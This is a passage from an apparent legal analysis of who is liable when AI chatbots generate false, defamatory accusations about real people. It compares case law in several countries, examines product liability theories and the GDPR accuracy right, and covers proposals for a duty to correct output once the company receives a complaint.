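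The comparison came from *Byrne v Deane* (1937), about a defamatory notice on a golf club's wall. de Wilde (2013), in *Tamiz v Google Inc*, explains that leaving the notice up counted as taking part in its publication. By the same logic, Google was arguably a publisher of the comments once it had received a complaint and had enough time to act. Tamiz still lost, because the blogger removed the comments about five weeks after Google received Tamiz's letter and the court thought any harm in between was too trivial to justify a trial.

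Even if an English judge followed *Designtechnica* and held that a chatbot company does not publish a sentence when its software first produces it, the claimant could still argue under *Tamiz* that the company became responsible for repetitions after he complained. On the facts of *Starbuck*, where all 22 outputs came after two lawyers' letters, an English claimant could use the letters to prove publication and would not have to prove actual malice.

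The notice board is still an awkward comparison, because someone who chooses to leave a notice up knows what it says, whereas a chatbot's next answer may be worded differently. A judge would have to decide whether a company can acquiesce in statements its chatbot has not yet generated.

### Where the link ends

Canada's leading case concerns hyperlinks. Jon Newton wrote a blog post about free speech with links to articles that Wayne Crookes considered defamatory, and Crookes sued him as their publisher. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Newton in *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), with Justice Abella holding for the majority that a link by itself is never publication of the page behind it. She reasoned that a link resembles a footnote, and that a reader who follows it leaves one source for another. A writer can still be liable if the text around the link repeats the defamatory content, and two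 other judges would also have allowed liability where that text endorses it.

The rule seems to protect an Overview's links but not its prose. Anyone who read there that MacIsaac was a sex offender read it on Google's own page, and if the Overview produced the accusation by combining material from different pages, no linked page contained it. Howard Winkler, a Canadian defamation lawyer who was not involved in the case, told the National Post that he found it hard to imagine Google escaping the conclusion that it was the publisher.

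Google has treated the words around a link as riskier than the link. In 2006 a former employee falsely posted online that a property developer had been convicted of child molestation. For years Google removed the link from its Canadian results on request. It changed its policy after *Crookes* and restored the link in 2015, but without the title, snippet or stored copy of the page, so that its own results displayed nothing defamatory.

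The developer, known in court as A.B., sued in Quebec, where civil law applies and libel depends on fault. In *A.B. c. Google*, decided in February 2026, three judges of the Quebec Court of Appeal held Google liable even for the bare link. A 2001 provincial statute does not require search engines to monitor what they index, but it obliges them to act once they become aware of illicit activity. The court required reasonable certainty, not mere allegations. Google had that certainty because the police had certified in 2009 that A.B. had no convictions, and whether a person has a conviction is a matter of fact.

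The judges cut his compensation from C$500,000 to C$25,000 but added C$1.5 million in punitive damages. Sookman (2026), in *Quebec IT Framework Act decision impact on search engines*, notes that the order to remove the link applies only in Quebec. Winkler doubts the decision will have much influence in other provinces because it rests on Quebec legislation.

The case did not involve AI, but it bears on generated text in two ways. The statute protects intermediaries, and the court wrote that this protection "does not apply to content creators", so a company whose software composed the accusation may not qualify for it. Also, a complainant can disprove an invented conviction with one document, which makes it hard for a company to claim it was unsure whether the accusation was true.

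### Australia's broad idea of a publisher

Australian judges have been more willing than Eady to treat automated output as publication. Michael Trkulja, a Melbourne man who had been shot in a restaurant, sued Google because its results associated him with the city's criminals. A jury found Google liable in 2012, and the trial judge upheld the verdict. According to Sookman's summary, the judge reasoned that a search engine publishes what its computers assemble when they work as intended.

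Trkulja later sued again, partly over image searches for Melbourne's underworld that showed his photograph among those of convicted criminals. Victoria's Court of Appeal dismissed the case, but in *Trkulja v Google LLC* (2018) the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, allowed it to proceed. The High Court thought it strongly arguable that Google published the results through its "intentional participation" in communicating them to users. The court did not decide whether Google was a publisher, because the judges first wanted evidence about how the system worked.

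On this approach, the company is a publisher if it intended its system to send answers to people, even if it did not intend or know the particular words. The High Court applied a similar idea in 2021, when it held that newspapers were publishers of readers' comments on their Facebook pages because the newspapers had invited and encouraged those comments. If inviting other people's comments is enough, running software that writes the answer would seem to be enough too.

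The Australian case that most helps Google is *Google LLC v Defteros* (2022). George Defteros, a solicitor who had acted for gangland figures, complained about a search result that linked to an old article in *The Age*. Google left the result up, and he won A$40,000. The High Court reversed the award by five votes to two, holding that a search result with a link helps people find an article but does not take part in communicating its contents. Defteros was suing over the newspaper's words, not Google's. In 2024 New South Wales also exempted search engines from liability for automated results that only identify a web page, for example by its title, link or an extract, but an Overview that answers the question does more than identify a page.

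In 2025 a Sydney newspaper published an illustrated story about a historical child murder and credited the illustrator. Google's AI summaries then named the illustrator as the alleged murderer, according to UTS (2026), a page from the University of Technology Sydney. *Defteros* would do little to help Google against such a claim, because the newspaper never made that accusation. Google corrected the error quickly, which would affect damages and whether the illustrator could show serious harm, which most Australian states have required plaintiffs to prove since 2021.

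Nobody has tested these arguments on a chatbot in an Australian court, though Brian Hood nearly did. Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Victoria, had helped expose a bribery scandal involving a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. In 2023 members of the public told him that ChatGPT described him as one of the culprits. It also stated that he had gone to prison. His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the falsehood, the same period Australian law normally gives a publisher to offer amends before a claimant may sue.

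*Libel by Chatbot* (Browning, 2026) lists the episode as "Brian Hood v. OpenAI", but Hood never sued. OpenAI dealt with the problem by filtering his name. In a suit, he could have pointed to a serious accusation against him and to readers who had come forward, but he would have had to serve an American company and pay for a novel case about output that had already stopped.

### Could a model operator use the English defences?

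Before any defence is considered, a claimant in England must show under section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. For a business, that means serious financial loss. A claim like Walters's would probably fail this test because Riehl did not believe the output, as Tedone suggests. Tedone adds that outputs vary so much between users that it is hard to measure how far a falsehood spread.

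A claim can still succeed when few people saw the falsehood. Suppose Daniel Marsh, the imaginary dentist, practised in Leeds and a chatbot told one person that he had billed for work he never did. If that person was a patient, the harm might be modest, but if they worked for his regulator or his bank, a court could well find it serious. MacIsaac would have had a good chance of passing the serious harm test, because his concert was cancelled and a community believed the accusation.

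Section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 offers a defence to defendants who can show that they were not the "author, editor or publisher" of the statement, took reasonable care, and neither knew nor had reason to believe that they were contributing to a defamatory publication. The Act defines the author as the originator of the statement and the publisher as a business that issues material to the public. Someone who only operates a system by which a statement is retrieved or made available does not count as any of these.

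A chatbot company might argue that no person originated the sentence and that a private reply is not issued to the public. If a judge accepted both points, the case would depend on the company's care and knowledge, much as in America, except that the company would bear the burden of proof. The Act requires courts to consider the author's previous conduct, and a model's record of inventing crimes would be unlikely to help the company.

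Disclaimers could also weaken an AI company's defence. Lord Esher excused the newspaper sellers because they had no reason to think that the paper was likely to contain a libel, whereas OpenAI used to warn that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people. Addleshaw Goddard, an English law firm, thinks that such notices give little protection against a defamed third party and start to look like an admission. A complaint is stronger evidence of knowledge. CMS's *Tamiz v Google* explains that the defence was not certain to succeed in that case, because the judges thought it arguable that some time after the complaint Google had reason to believe it was contributing to a libel.

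Section 10 of the 2013 Act allows a claim against someone other than the author, editor or publisher only if it is not reasonably practicable to sue one of them. This would help a company whose chatbot accurately quoted a newspaper, because Marsh could sue the newspaper. It should not help a company whose chatbot invented the accusation, because either the company is the author and section 10 does not apply, or there is no author to sue and the claim can proceed.

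Section 5 protects a website operator if it shows that it did not post the statement. Parliament wrote it for comments and reviews, where a claimant can pursue the person who posted them. To use it for a chatbot's reply, a company would have to persuade a judge that the user who typed the question had posted the answer. OpenAI made a similar argument about Riehl in Georgia. Even if the judge agreed, the defence could fail if the claimant could not identify the poster and the operator mishandled the complaint.

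Claimants who fail the serious harm test may still have a claim in data protection law, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) mentions. Libel claimants normally have only one year to sue. Under the 2013 Act, publishing substantially the same statement again does not restart that year, and Cleary asks whether a later answer to a new prompt would count as the same statement. Under this rule, the year starts only with a first publication "to the public", so a company that called its chatbot's replies private to avoid being a publisher under the 1996 Act would have trouble claiming that the year had started.

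## When developer, deployer and user are different people

Google trained the model behind its Overviews and also showed the answers to readers, and OpenAI did both for ChatGPT. With many products, different companies do these two jobs. Suppose a start-up, the deployer, sells an assistant that helps people choose a dentist, built on a model from a larger company, the developer. A user asks about Daniel Marsh, the imaginary dentist in Duluth, and reads that he billed insurers for work he never did. She copies the sentence into a neighbourhood group online, and Marsh loses patients. He has to work out which of the two companies he can sue, and whether the user is liable to him.

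### The deployer and its supplier

The start-up is the easiest to classify. A court would ask whether it communicated the accusation to somebody, and it is a publisher because it did so on its own page, under its own name, using instructions it had written for the model. It can point out that a supplier's software composed the words, but that helps only a little, because a newspaper that prints a news agency's story is also responsible for it. American courts often find that a newspaper took reasonable care if it reprinted a reputable agency's story and had no reason to doubt it. A start-up could make the same argument about a well-regarded model, but agencies check their facts before sending stories out, whereas developers usually warn customers to do the checking themselves.

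The start-up could also invoke Section 230, which protects a service from claims over information supplied by "another information content provider", and argue that the developer was that provider. No court is known to have ruled on this argument. If it worked, the start-up would avoid liability by showing that the developer created the accusation, so the developer could hardly claim that someone else had. The argument should fail if the start-up's own instructions, or the pages it fed into the model, helped to produce the falsehood.

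The developer's position depends on where the model runs. Many deployers send each question through an API to the developer's servers, which generate the text and send it back. In that case, the developer's machines produce the accusation and send it out for someone to read. The developer's closest traditional role is that of author, although an author normally knows what he has written. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* argues that much of the analysis depends on technical details. Here, a court would want to know which company controlled the safeguard that failed.

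Dave Fanning, an Irish radio presenter, sued over an article that involved even more parties. On 11 October 2023, a site called BNN Breaking published "Prominent Irish Broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct" with his photograph. Fanning had no connection to the trial. The defendant was another broadcaster, whom the court later acquitted, as RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported. Microsoft's news portal MSN carried the article the same day, and Irish users of Microsoft's Edge browser could see it for hours, according to MediaPost's *AI Garages*.

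A BNN employee told The New York Times that the site had used a chatbot to paraphrase another outlet's report. BNN's article said that the broadcaster's name was being withheld for legal reasons, so only the photograph linked it to Fanning. His lawyers believed that a news-collecting program might have malfunctioned and attached the photograph. Whether or not it did, the chatbot's developer may have contributed nothing defamatory, and Fanning did not sue the developer.

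BNN was a publisher by any definition. Microsoft's status is less clear. It licensed and republished BNN's articles, as it did those of Bloomberg and *The Wall Street Journal*, according to Pixel Envy's *BNN Breaking Was an A.I. Sham*. Irish law, like English law, has a defence for people who were not the author, editor or publisher and took reasonable care. Microsoft reprinted the articles on its own pages, which weakens any comparison with a newsagent. If a judge did treat it as a distributor, its care in choosing BNN would matter a good deal. Microsoft did not comment on the case but said it had ended the licence, according to beSpacific's *It Looked Like a Reliable News Site*.

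In January 2024 Mr Justice Cian Ferriter let Fanning serve the claim on BNN in Hong Kong. He did not yet allow service on Microsoft's American parent company, because he wanted to know whether it controlled any MSN service that had carried the article. Fanning was also suing an Irish Microsoft subsidiary, so the deployer can be more than one company in the same corporate group. BNN went dormant that April. No later ruling is known.

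### Gemma and the weights that nobody can recall

Some developers give their models away. Google publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its Gemma models, and anyone who downloads them can run Gemma on their own computer. In October 2025 people could also use Gemma through Google's API or on AI Studio, a Google website where software developers try out models.

On 29 October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked a Google vice-president, Markham Erickson, about Gemma's false answers on Robby Starbuck, who was already suing Google. Erickson replied that hallucinations were a known issue and that Google was working to reduce them. The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive about an answer concerning herself. Gemma had responded to the prompt "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" with a story about her 1987 campaign for the state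 senate, in which a state trooper alleged that she had pressured him to get her prescription drugs and that their relationship included non-consensual acts. She ran in 1998, not 1987, and nobody had made such an accusation. The links under the answer led to error pages and unrelated articles.

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio within days but kept it available through the API, according to a TechCrunch report that Senator Marsha Blackburn's office reprinted as *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025). Google said it had seen non-developers asking the model factual questions and had "never intended this to be a consumer tool". It also said that it built Gemma for developers and researchers (Nusca, *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her*, 2025).

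That explanation helps Google somewhat on how a reader would understand the answer, since an engineer testing a raw model expects mistakes. It helps less on other points. Google was both developer and deployer on AI Studio, and its own website displayed the text. Google also admitted knowing that other people were using the model this way, and a court assessing care would consider the uses a company could foresee as well as the ones it intended. Blackburn's case would have been harder if one of her staff typed the question to check up on Gemma, because the false story may then have deceived nobody. She did not say who typed it, and she is not known to have sued.

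Removing the model from AI Studio did not affect copies that other people had already downloaded. In a second letter, on 19 November, Blackburn wrote that 200 million people had downloaded the model and that developers had built it into hundreds of applications. The first figure probably counts downloads rather than people, since one engineer may download the same model many times, but her point about containment is correct. A downloaded copy generates the sentence about Marsh without using Google's computers, so Google has no log of the question and cannot filter the answer or correct the copy. It can release a better version, but nobody has to switch to it. Whoever runs the copy can add a filter for Marsh's name, but can also remove any safeguards Google trained into the model.

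None of the traditional roles fits a developer in that position. Google supplied a model that somebody else ran, and it neither wrote the sentence about Marsh nor passed it on to anyone. It also differs from the maker of a printing press, because a model supplies the words, while a press prints only what the printer sets.

Blackburn's best argument was that Google's flagship model, Gemini, did not invent an accusation when given the same question, which she took as proof that Google could have prevented Gemma's answer. But Gemini is a different and generally larger system, and safeguards that run on Google's servers are not included when someone downloads Gemma's weights. The comparison shows only that a company running a model can avoid such an answer, which counts against the builders of the hundreds of applications that use Gemma as much as against Google. To blame Google for the weights,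 a claimant would have to show that Google could have trained the precaution into them, for instance by teaching the model to decline questions about crimes when it has no source.

Websites such as Hugging Face store weights that developers upload. Such a host is closest to a distributor, but it can't find a libel by opening the file, as a bookseller can by opening a book, because the file consists of billions of numbers. It could help Marsh only by removing the whole model, including for people who use it lawfully. In the United States, Section 230 should protect a host well, since someone else supplied the file. But a host becomes a deployer if visitors can type questions on its page and its own servers generate the answers.

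### The user who asks

A user who types a question and reads the answer has normally published nothing, because she is the third party who received the libel from someone else. Companies often reply that the user provoked the false statement. Google argued this against Starbuck, but Judge Adams left the matter for discovery.

Responsibility depends partly on whether the accusation came from the user or the model. The question about Blackburn was leading, but its truthful answer was no, and the model supplied the trooper, the drugs and the campaign. A user who instead asks for a convincing news report about a senator assaulting a trooper has supplied the accusation herself, and she knows it is fiction. If she then posts the report, she is effectively its author, and the company's role is much closer to that of a word processor's maker.

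In an intermediate case, a user tries twenty prompts until one produces something damaging. That effort is good evidence that ordinary users would not have seen the falsehood, so the likely harm is smaller. It may also suggest that the company's safeguards worked reasonably well. But if a stranger later gets the same answer by asking a simple question, the falsehood has still been published to that stranger.

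OpenAI argued in *Walters* that its terms of service made the user the owner of the output and responsible for publishing it. Such terms can matter a great deal between the companies and their users. For example, the developer's contract may require the start-up to reimburse it if Marsh sues. This does not weaken Marsh's claim, because Marsh is not a party to these agreements. A claimant who has agreed to the terms as a customer is in a worse position.

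### The claimant who clicked "Next"

According to Eugene Volokh, Bing's answer about Jeffery Battle, a customer, first described him as an aerospace expert and adjunct professor, then continued with the life of a different man, a convicted terrorist. OpenAI had developed the underlying technology and Microsoft deployed it in Bing, but Battle, who had no lawyer, sued only Microsoft.

He had opened a Microsoft account in December 2003. Microsoft updates its services agreement every 12 to 18 months and shows users a window they cannot get past without clicking "Next". The agreement sends disputes to private arbitration. It defines a dispute "as broad as it can be", covering any claim about Microsoft's services "under any legal theory", including tort, which includes libel. The listed services include Bing and Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot.

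In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), Judge Lydia Kay Griggsby of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland enforced the arbitration clause in Microsoft's terms and put the case on hold. Battle objected that Microsoft had introduced new terms after he sued on 7 July 2023. He clicked through an update that October, but the August 2022 version contained essentially the same clause, and Griggsby found no evidence of fraud. Customers may reject a change to the clause by mailing a signed letter within thirty days, but few people can be expected to do so.

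The ruling is weakest in its finding that Battle's claims arose "from his use of Microsoft services". His libel claim arose from what Bing showed to anyone who searched for his name, and he would have had it even if he had never opened an account. Battle did not make this argument, and the judge noted that he had not substantively answered Microsoft's. A claimant with a lawyer could argue that nobody who signs up for email expects to give up the right to sue over a false accusation of terrorism. But the arbitration clause covers any claim "concerning" the services, and federal courts resolve doubts about scope in favour of arbitration.

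Large AI companies also run email, search and office software, so many people accused in their models' output will have accepted terms like these. An arbitrator could award Battle the same damages as a court, but could not order Microsoft to do anything that affects other people, and arbitrators' decisions set no precedent. Marsh would do better against the start-up if he had never used its assistant.

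### The user who reposts

A person who repeats a libel is ordinarily as liable as the one who first made it, so the user who copied the sentence about Marsh into a neighbourhood group is its publisher. A court would ask whether she took reasonable care before posting it. Michael Lambert imagines a reporter who puts a chatbot's claims about a football player's arrest into an article without checking them. That reporter would probably fail the test. In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves would treat careless reposters like incompetent or unscrupulous journalists relying on a bad source.

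American law may still protect Marsh's neighbour. Section 230 protects a "provider or user" of an online service, and in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) the Supreme Court of California applied it to a woman who had reposted somebody else's article to internet newsgroups. The neighbour could argue that the sentence came from another information content provider because the start-up's assistant generated it. If what the models generate counts as the companies' own content, she has a good defence, unless she shaped the accusation through her prompt or added to it. Section 230 would not protect a printed newspaper, or a reporter's own article even if it appeared online.

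Lidsky and Daves would also shift part of the burden from companies to their users. They propose that a company should warn users about hallucinations and keep search records for a limited time, so that victims can prove who read what. A company that did both would count as a distributor. The records would help Marsh a great deal because he could find out who saw the accusation. The rest of the proposal is less attractive to him, because many of the people who cost him money will never repost anything and most chatbots already carry warnings. A developer also cannot keep records of what other people generate from downloaded weights.

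### Calling the false answer a defective product

Some scholars would rather avoid the question of who published the falsehood. In *Bots Behaving Badly*, Nina Brown, a media-law professor at Syracuse, argues that defamation law requires a state of mind that is hard to find in a chatbot or its developers. In the introduction, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, she suggests using product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods, both as a replacement for libel claims and as a way to judge fault within a libel suit.

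In a product claim, Marsh would not need to show that anyone published a statement. He would argue that the assistant was defective because a safer design was feasible, such as one that checked for a source before accusing a named person. In a libel claim, he would still have to prove publication, falsehood and harm, and the availability of a safer design would bear only on negligence, as Musser and colleagues suggested in *Walters*. Volokh also finds design-defect law a helpful analogy in *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy).

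Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they warn that rules which depend on intention might shield the use of AI from liability because the software has no intentions, and they propose objective standards instead. In a libel case, a court would then ask whether a company did enough to reduce the risk of false accusations, regardless of what anyone there knew about Marsh. They want the law to focus on the people and companies that "design, deploy, offer and use" AI, which suits cases with a chain of defendants.

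But the proposal would change little for a private claimant like Marsh, who already has to prove only negligence, which is an objective standard. An objective standard would be a large change for a public figure like Starbuck, but the Supreme Court derived the actual malice rule from the Constitution, so neither a state court nor a legislature can replace it.

Jane Bambauer starts with whether a company owes any care to the person its words harm. Her 2023 article *Negligent AI Speech* suggests that courts begin by assuming the same duties of care for AI output as for search results and the mass media, according to James's summary. Courts rarely make authors and publishers pay for careless advice, so this presumption would defeat many claims by users who followed a chatbot's bad instructions. It would not defeat Marsh's claim, because newspapers do owe people care not to libel them. The comparison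 with search results points the other way on libel, since Section 230 usually protects the company that displays them.

Ramakrishnan, also at Yale, prefers ordinary negligence to the rival schemes for general-purpose models, partly because it takes account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. Those benefits matter in Marsh's case, because a filter that blocked every question about dentists would prevent the libel but also stop patients from learning about a real fraud.

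### Mushrooms, reputations and free speech

Product liability developed from cases about exploding bottles and badly built cars. It generally compensates injury to people and property, and courts usually leave purely financial losses to contract law. Marsh has no contract with the start-up and no physical injury. Brown replies that the field adapts easily to new technologies, and judges have extended it before. But a court asked to extend it to reputation would wonder why libel law, which exists to protect reputation, was not enough. Brown's second version avoids this problem because it takes the type of harm from libel law.

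The next obstacle is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a case brought by two people who needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked using a reference book. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, even if they are defective. "We place a high priority on the unfettered exchange of ideas," the judges wrote, in a passage quoted in the Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI*. They worried that liability would stop authors from writing about subjects in which a mistake could injure somebody.

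*Winter* left some product liability claims open. The judges distinguished earlier cases that had treated navigation charts for pilots as products, reasoning that a chart is a technical tool like a compass, and remarked that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product. A company that sells an assistant for choosing dentists is selling something much like a tool, but it would argue that Marsh, like the mushroom pickers, is complaining about a statement.

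Free speech is the hardest obstacle, because a claimant cannot avoid the constitutional rules on libel by giving the claim another name. When the preacher Jerry Falwell sued *Hustler* magazine for emotional distress over a parody, the Supreme Court held in 1988 that he still had to prove actual malice. Strict product liability for a false sentence would conflict with *Gertz*, which forbids liability for defamation without fault, and would face Judge Cason's objection in *Walters*. A product theory can therefore give a private claimant a negligence test, but probably not an easier standard.

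Salib (2024) argues that a model's outputs are not protected speech, because nobody with constitutional rights communicates anything through them. In his view, the companies do not conceive or endorse the answers, and the users only ask the questions. If he is right, the fault rules from *New York Times v. Sullivan* might not apply. But a libel claimant could also struggle to say whose statement he was suing over, so a product liability claim would become the natural one.

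Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, thinks a language model's output is probably protected but is still subject to libel law, like any other speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* bases protection on the reader's right to receive information. This argument seems the most relevant for Marsh, since readers gain nothing from a false accusation but would lose something if companies blocked true ones.

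### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The closest evidence of how judges treat these arguments comes from a lawsuit over a suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. He had become obsessed with a chatbot on Character.AI, Character Technologies' app for chatting with fictional characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let nearly all of the claims proceed and declined "at this stage in the litigation" to treat the output as speech, as Bambauer's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* reported the next day.

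Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. This distinction is close to the one in *Winter*. Garcia had complained, among other things, that the app did not check users' ages, and Conway reasoned that such defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

Marsh could make the same argument, that the missing source check was the defect and the accusation only its result. It is less convincing in his case because a judge can assess an age check without reading any conversations, whereas the missing source check injured Marsh only because one sentence was false. The Massachusetts suit over Instagram, which also survived, helps him little for the same reason.

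In January 2026 the parties to *Garcia* agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Tort suits continue, and one tracker counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, according to the Free Speech Center. Few libel suits have used the product liability theory. Battle pleaded two product claims, which went to arbitration with the rest, and Ashley MacIsaac alleged a defective design in Ontario before he dropped his suit.

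Conway's treatment of Google may prove more useful to libel claimants than her holding about the app. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed to the model inside Character.AI, and Conway allowed a claim against Google as a component maker to proceed. Ordinarily, a company that supplies a sound component is not responsible for what others build with it unless it was substantially involved in integrating the component into their product. In Marsh's case, that rule would give a good defence to a developer that merely licensed a general model, but a much weaker one to a developer whose engineers had helped the start-up adapt the model to answer questions about individual dentists.

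## What a duty to correct after notice would require

Daniel Marsh, the imaginary dentist, may care more about stopping the accusation than about which company pays him. Robby Starbuck, James Keene and the Munich publishers all complained before they sued, and each says the falsehoods came back. American judges have treated such complaints as evidence of what the company knew, but none has set out in detail what the company should do after receiving one. Eugene Volokh sketched an answer in his 2023 article *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output*.

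### Notice and blocking

Volokh's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a draft chapter of the article, uses the example of a man he calls R.R. A chatbot generated an account of a federal case against R.R., with quotations attributed to news reports. The case never happened, and the quotations do not appear in the publications named. The argument depends on what changes once R.R. writes to the company.

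The company's engineers could not have known that their program would libel R.R. After his letter, an employee can search a news database for the quotations and look for a record of the prosecution. If neither turns up, somebody at the company knows that the program is stating a falsehood. If the company then does nothing and the program repeats the claim, Volokh argues, the company is publishing it with knowledge that it is false or reckless disregard for whether it is, which is actual malice. Even a public figure could then win. John Goldberg, a Harvard tort scholar who reviewed the article for JOTWELL, points out that private claimants should then be able to win too.

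Volokh compares the company to a reporter. If R.R. told a reporter that he had never pleaded guilty to anything, and the reporter printed the story without checking, a court would call that reckless. The newspaper in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* lost partly because nobody there listened to tapes that could have cleared the man it accused.

Volokh proposes a fairly modest remedy. The company would leave the model unchanged and add a program that checks each draft answer against a table of prohibited claims. Employees would add a row for each complaint they uphold. Volokh accepts that the filter will miss some rewordings and block some harmless mentions of R.R., because he thinks the law should require reasonable steps, not perfect ones. He would make the company prove that even this is impractical. Because OpenAI's model had scored near the 90th percentile on a bar exam, he thought the company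 could probably detect a name beside an embezzlement conviction.

Volokh's proposal has two limits. If a credible source made the accusation and its subject disputes it, he is inclined not to make the company investigate who is right. He also does not propose a separate duty to answer complaints. Ignoring a complaint makes the company culpable only for publishing the falsehood again, so a company whose program never repeats it owes R.R. nothing under this theory.

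### Booksellers, retractions and the right to accuracy

Volokh bases this duty on the rule that distributors such as bookshops become liable once they know of a libel. Some courts have extended the rule to libels posted in buildings. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeals court let a jury consider whether a tavern had published a libel on its washroom wall, because the bartender had not removed it after the victim's husband complained. An Ohio court rejected liability in a similar case in 1970. Volokh thinks an AI company should be at least as liable as a bookseller, since it built the program that composed the words.

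The comparison doesn't extend to the remedy. A wall's owner can wash off the accusation, but a chatbot company has to stop its software from generating it again, so it needs to know what counts as the same accusation.

Trademark law has faced part of this problem. Goodyear (2026) describes the notice-and-takedown system that judges created in *Tiffany v. eBay*, which requires a marketplace to remove a listing once it knows that the specific listing infringes. The U.S. copyright statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), has far more detailed rules. Tiffany lost because it had shown mostly that eBay knew about counterfeits in general. By analogy, a letter complaining that a chatbot "lies about me" would help a claimant much less than one that quotes the sentence, gives the question and date, and explains what is false.

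About thirty American states have retraction statutes, which deal with correcting what readers have already seen. California's covers news publications and broadcasters, but probably not chatbot companies. A claimant who wants damages beyond provable financial loss must demand a correction within twenty days of learning about the statement, and can't recover those damages if the publisher publishes a correction about as prominent as the original within three weeks. Texas's statute covers nearly every form of publication and requires a correction to reach substantially the same audience as the original. None of these statutes forces a publisher to correct anything, but they limit the damages it may owe if it does.

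A newspaper has trouble getting a correction to the people who read the original accusation, but a chatbot company that keeps logs could do it easily. It can find the conversations that contained the accusation and show those users a note, without telling Marsh who they are. Retraction statutes may therefore suit chatbots better than newspapers, although searching millions of private chats for Marsh's name would intrude on the people who typed them.

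European data protection law goes further, because it gives the person described a right to accuracy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the controller, meaning whoever decides how and why to process personal data, to keep the data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. People can ask for correction or erasure without proving that the error damaged their reputation or that a third person read it, and the controller normally has a month to reply.

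That last difference determined where Arve Hjalmar Holmen could seek a remedy. Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. Noyb (2025), a data protection group in Vienna, filed a complaint for him. According to the complaint, the answer described a father convicted of murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and of trying to murder the third. It also gave his real home town and the right number of sons. Nobody else is known to have read the answer, so he would probably have had no libel claim. He wrote to OpenAI and received a template reply.

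noyb asked the Norwegian data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model, meaning train it further on selected examples, until it produced accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on processing his data, with notice to everyone who had received the output. That would work much like a retraction.

An earlier noyb complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned only a public figure's wrong date of birth. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it for certain prompts, according to noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). noyb objects that the false information remains in the system. This may matter little to the public figure if the block works, but the law refers to erasing or rectifying data, and OpenAI offered only to block it.

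Both complaints ended up with the Irish Data Protection Commission because OpenAI has its European base in Dublin. The Austrian complaint was still pending in late 2025, according to noyb's log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, and Holmen's was with the Irish regulator in October 2026. That month Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, raised the issue of whether an invented statement is personal data at all, which could defeat such complaints early. His answer depends on whether the output appears factual or fictional. Holmen should do well on that test, since the story used his full name and real details and read like a news summary. The result would be different for a crime novel that someone asked a chatbot to write about him.

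Complainants have little reason to expect quick enforcement. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's regulator had imposed on OpenAI. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final decision any European regulator had made about ChatGPT's launch period, and says the court had not yet published its reasons. The fine concerned issues such as the legal basis for training and the lack of age checks, so the annulment did not settle how accurate a chatbot must be. The same article credits regulators with results that did not depend on fines, such as the privacy notice and training opt-out that OpenAI added within weeks of Italy's temporary ban in 2023.

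### An advertisement in Romania

The EU's highest court strengthened the data protection route in December 2025, in a case that did not involve AI. Someone had posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia, falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia took it down within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible* reports that she won at first, then lost on appeal because the court classed Russmedia as a mere host. A higher Romanian court referred the case to the EU court.

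The EU court held in *X v Russmedia* that the marketplace was a controller of the personal data in its users' advertisements and could not rely on the hosting exemption to avoid its GDPR duties. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the same goes for the exemption's successor in the Digital Services Act. For advertisements with sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, the operator must check before publication that the advertiser is the person shown or has that person's consent. WSGR Data Advisor's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) calls this a departure from long-standing case law.

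The court's position is stricter than Volokh's, because Russmedia's prompt response to a complaint was not enough. It would also be odd if a marketplace were a controller of text its users wrote but a company were not a controller of text its own software composed. However, the checks the court requires before publication cover a defined group of sensitive data. The GDPR deals with criminal convictions in a separate article, so an invented fraud would not automatically trigger those checks. No court is known to have applied *Russmedia* to a language model. *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) treats it as a judgment about who bears responsibilities under the GDPR, which will also be the first question in Holmen's case.

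### Checking the complaint

Suppose Marsh writes to a chatbot company. He encloses a screenshot, the question and the date, and says he has never been accused of fraud. An employee first has to decide whether to believe him.

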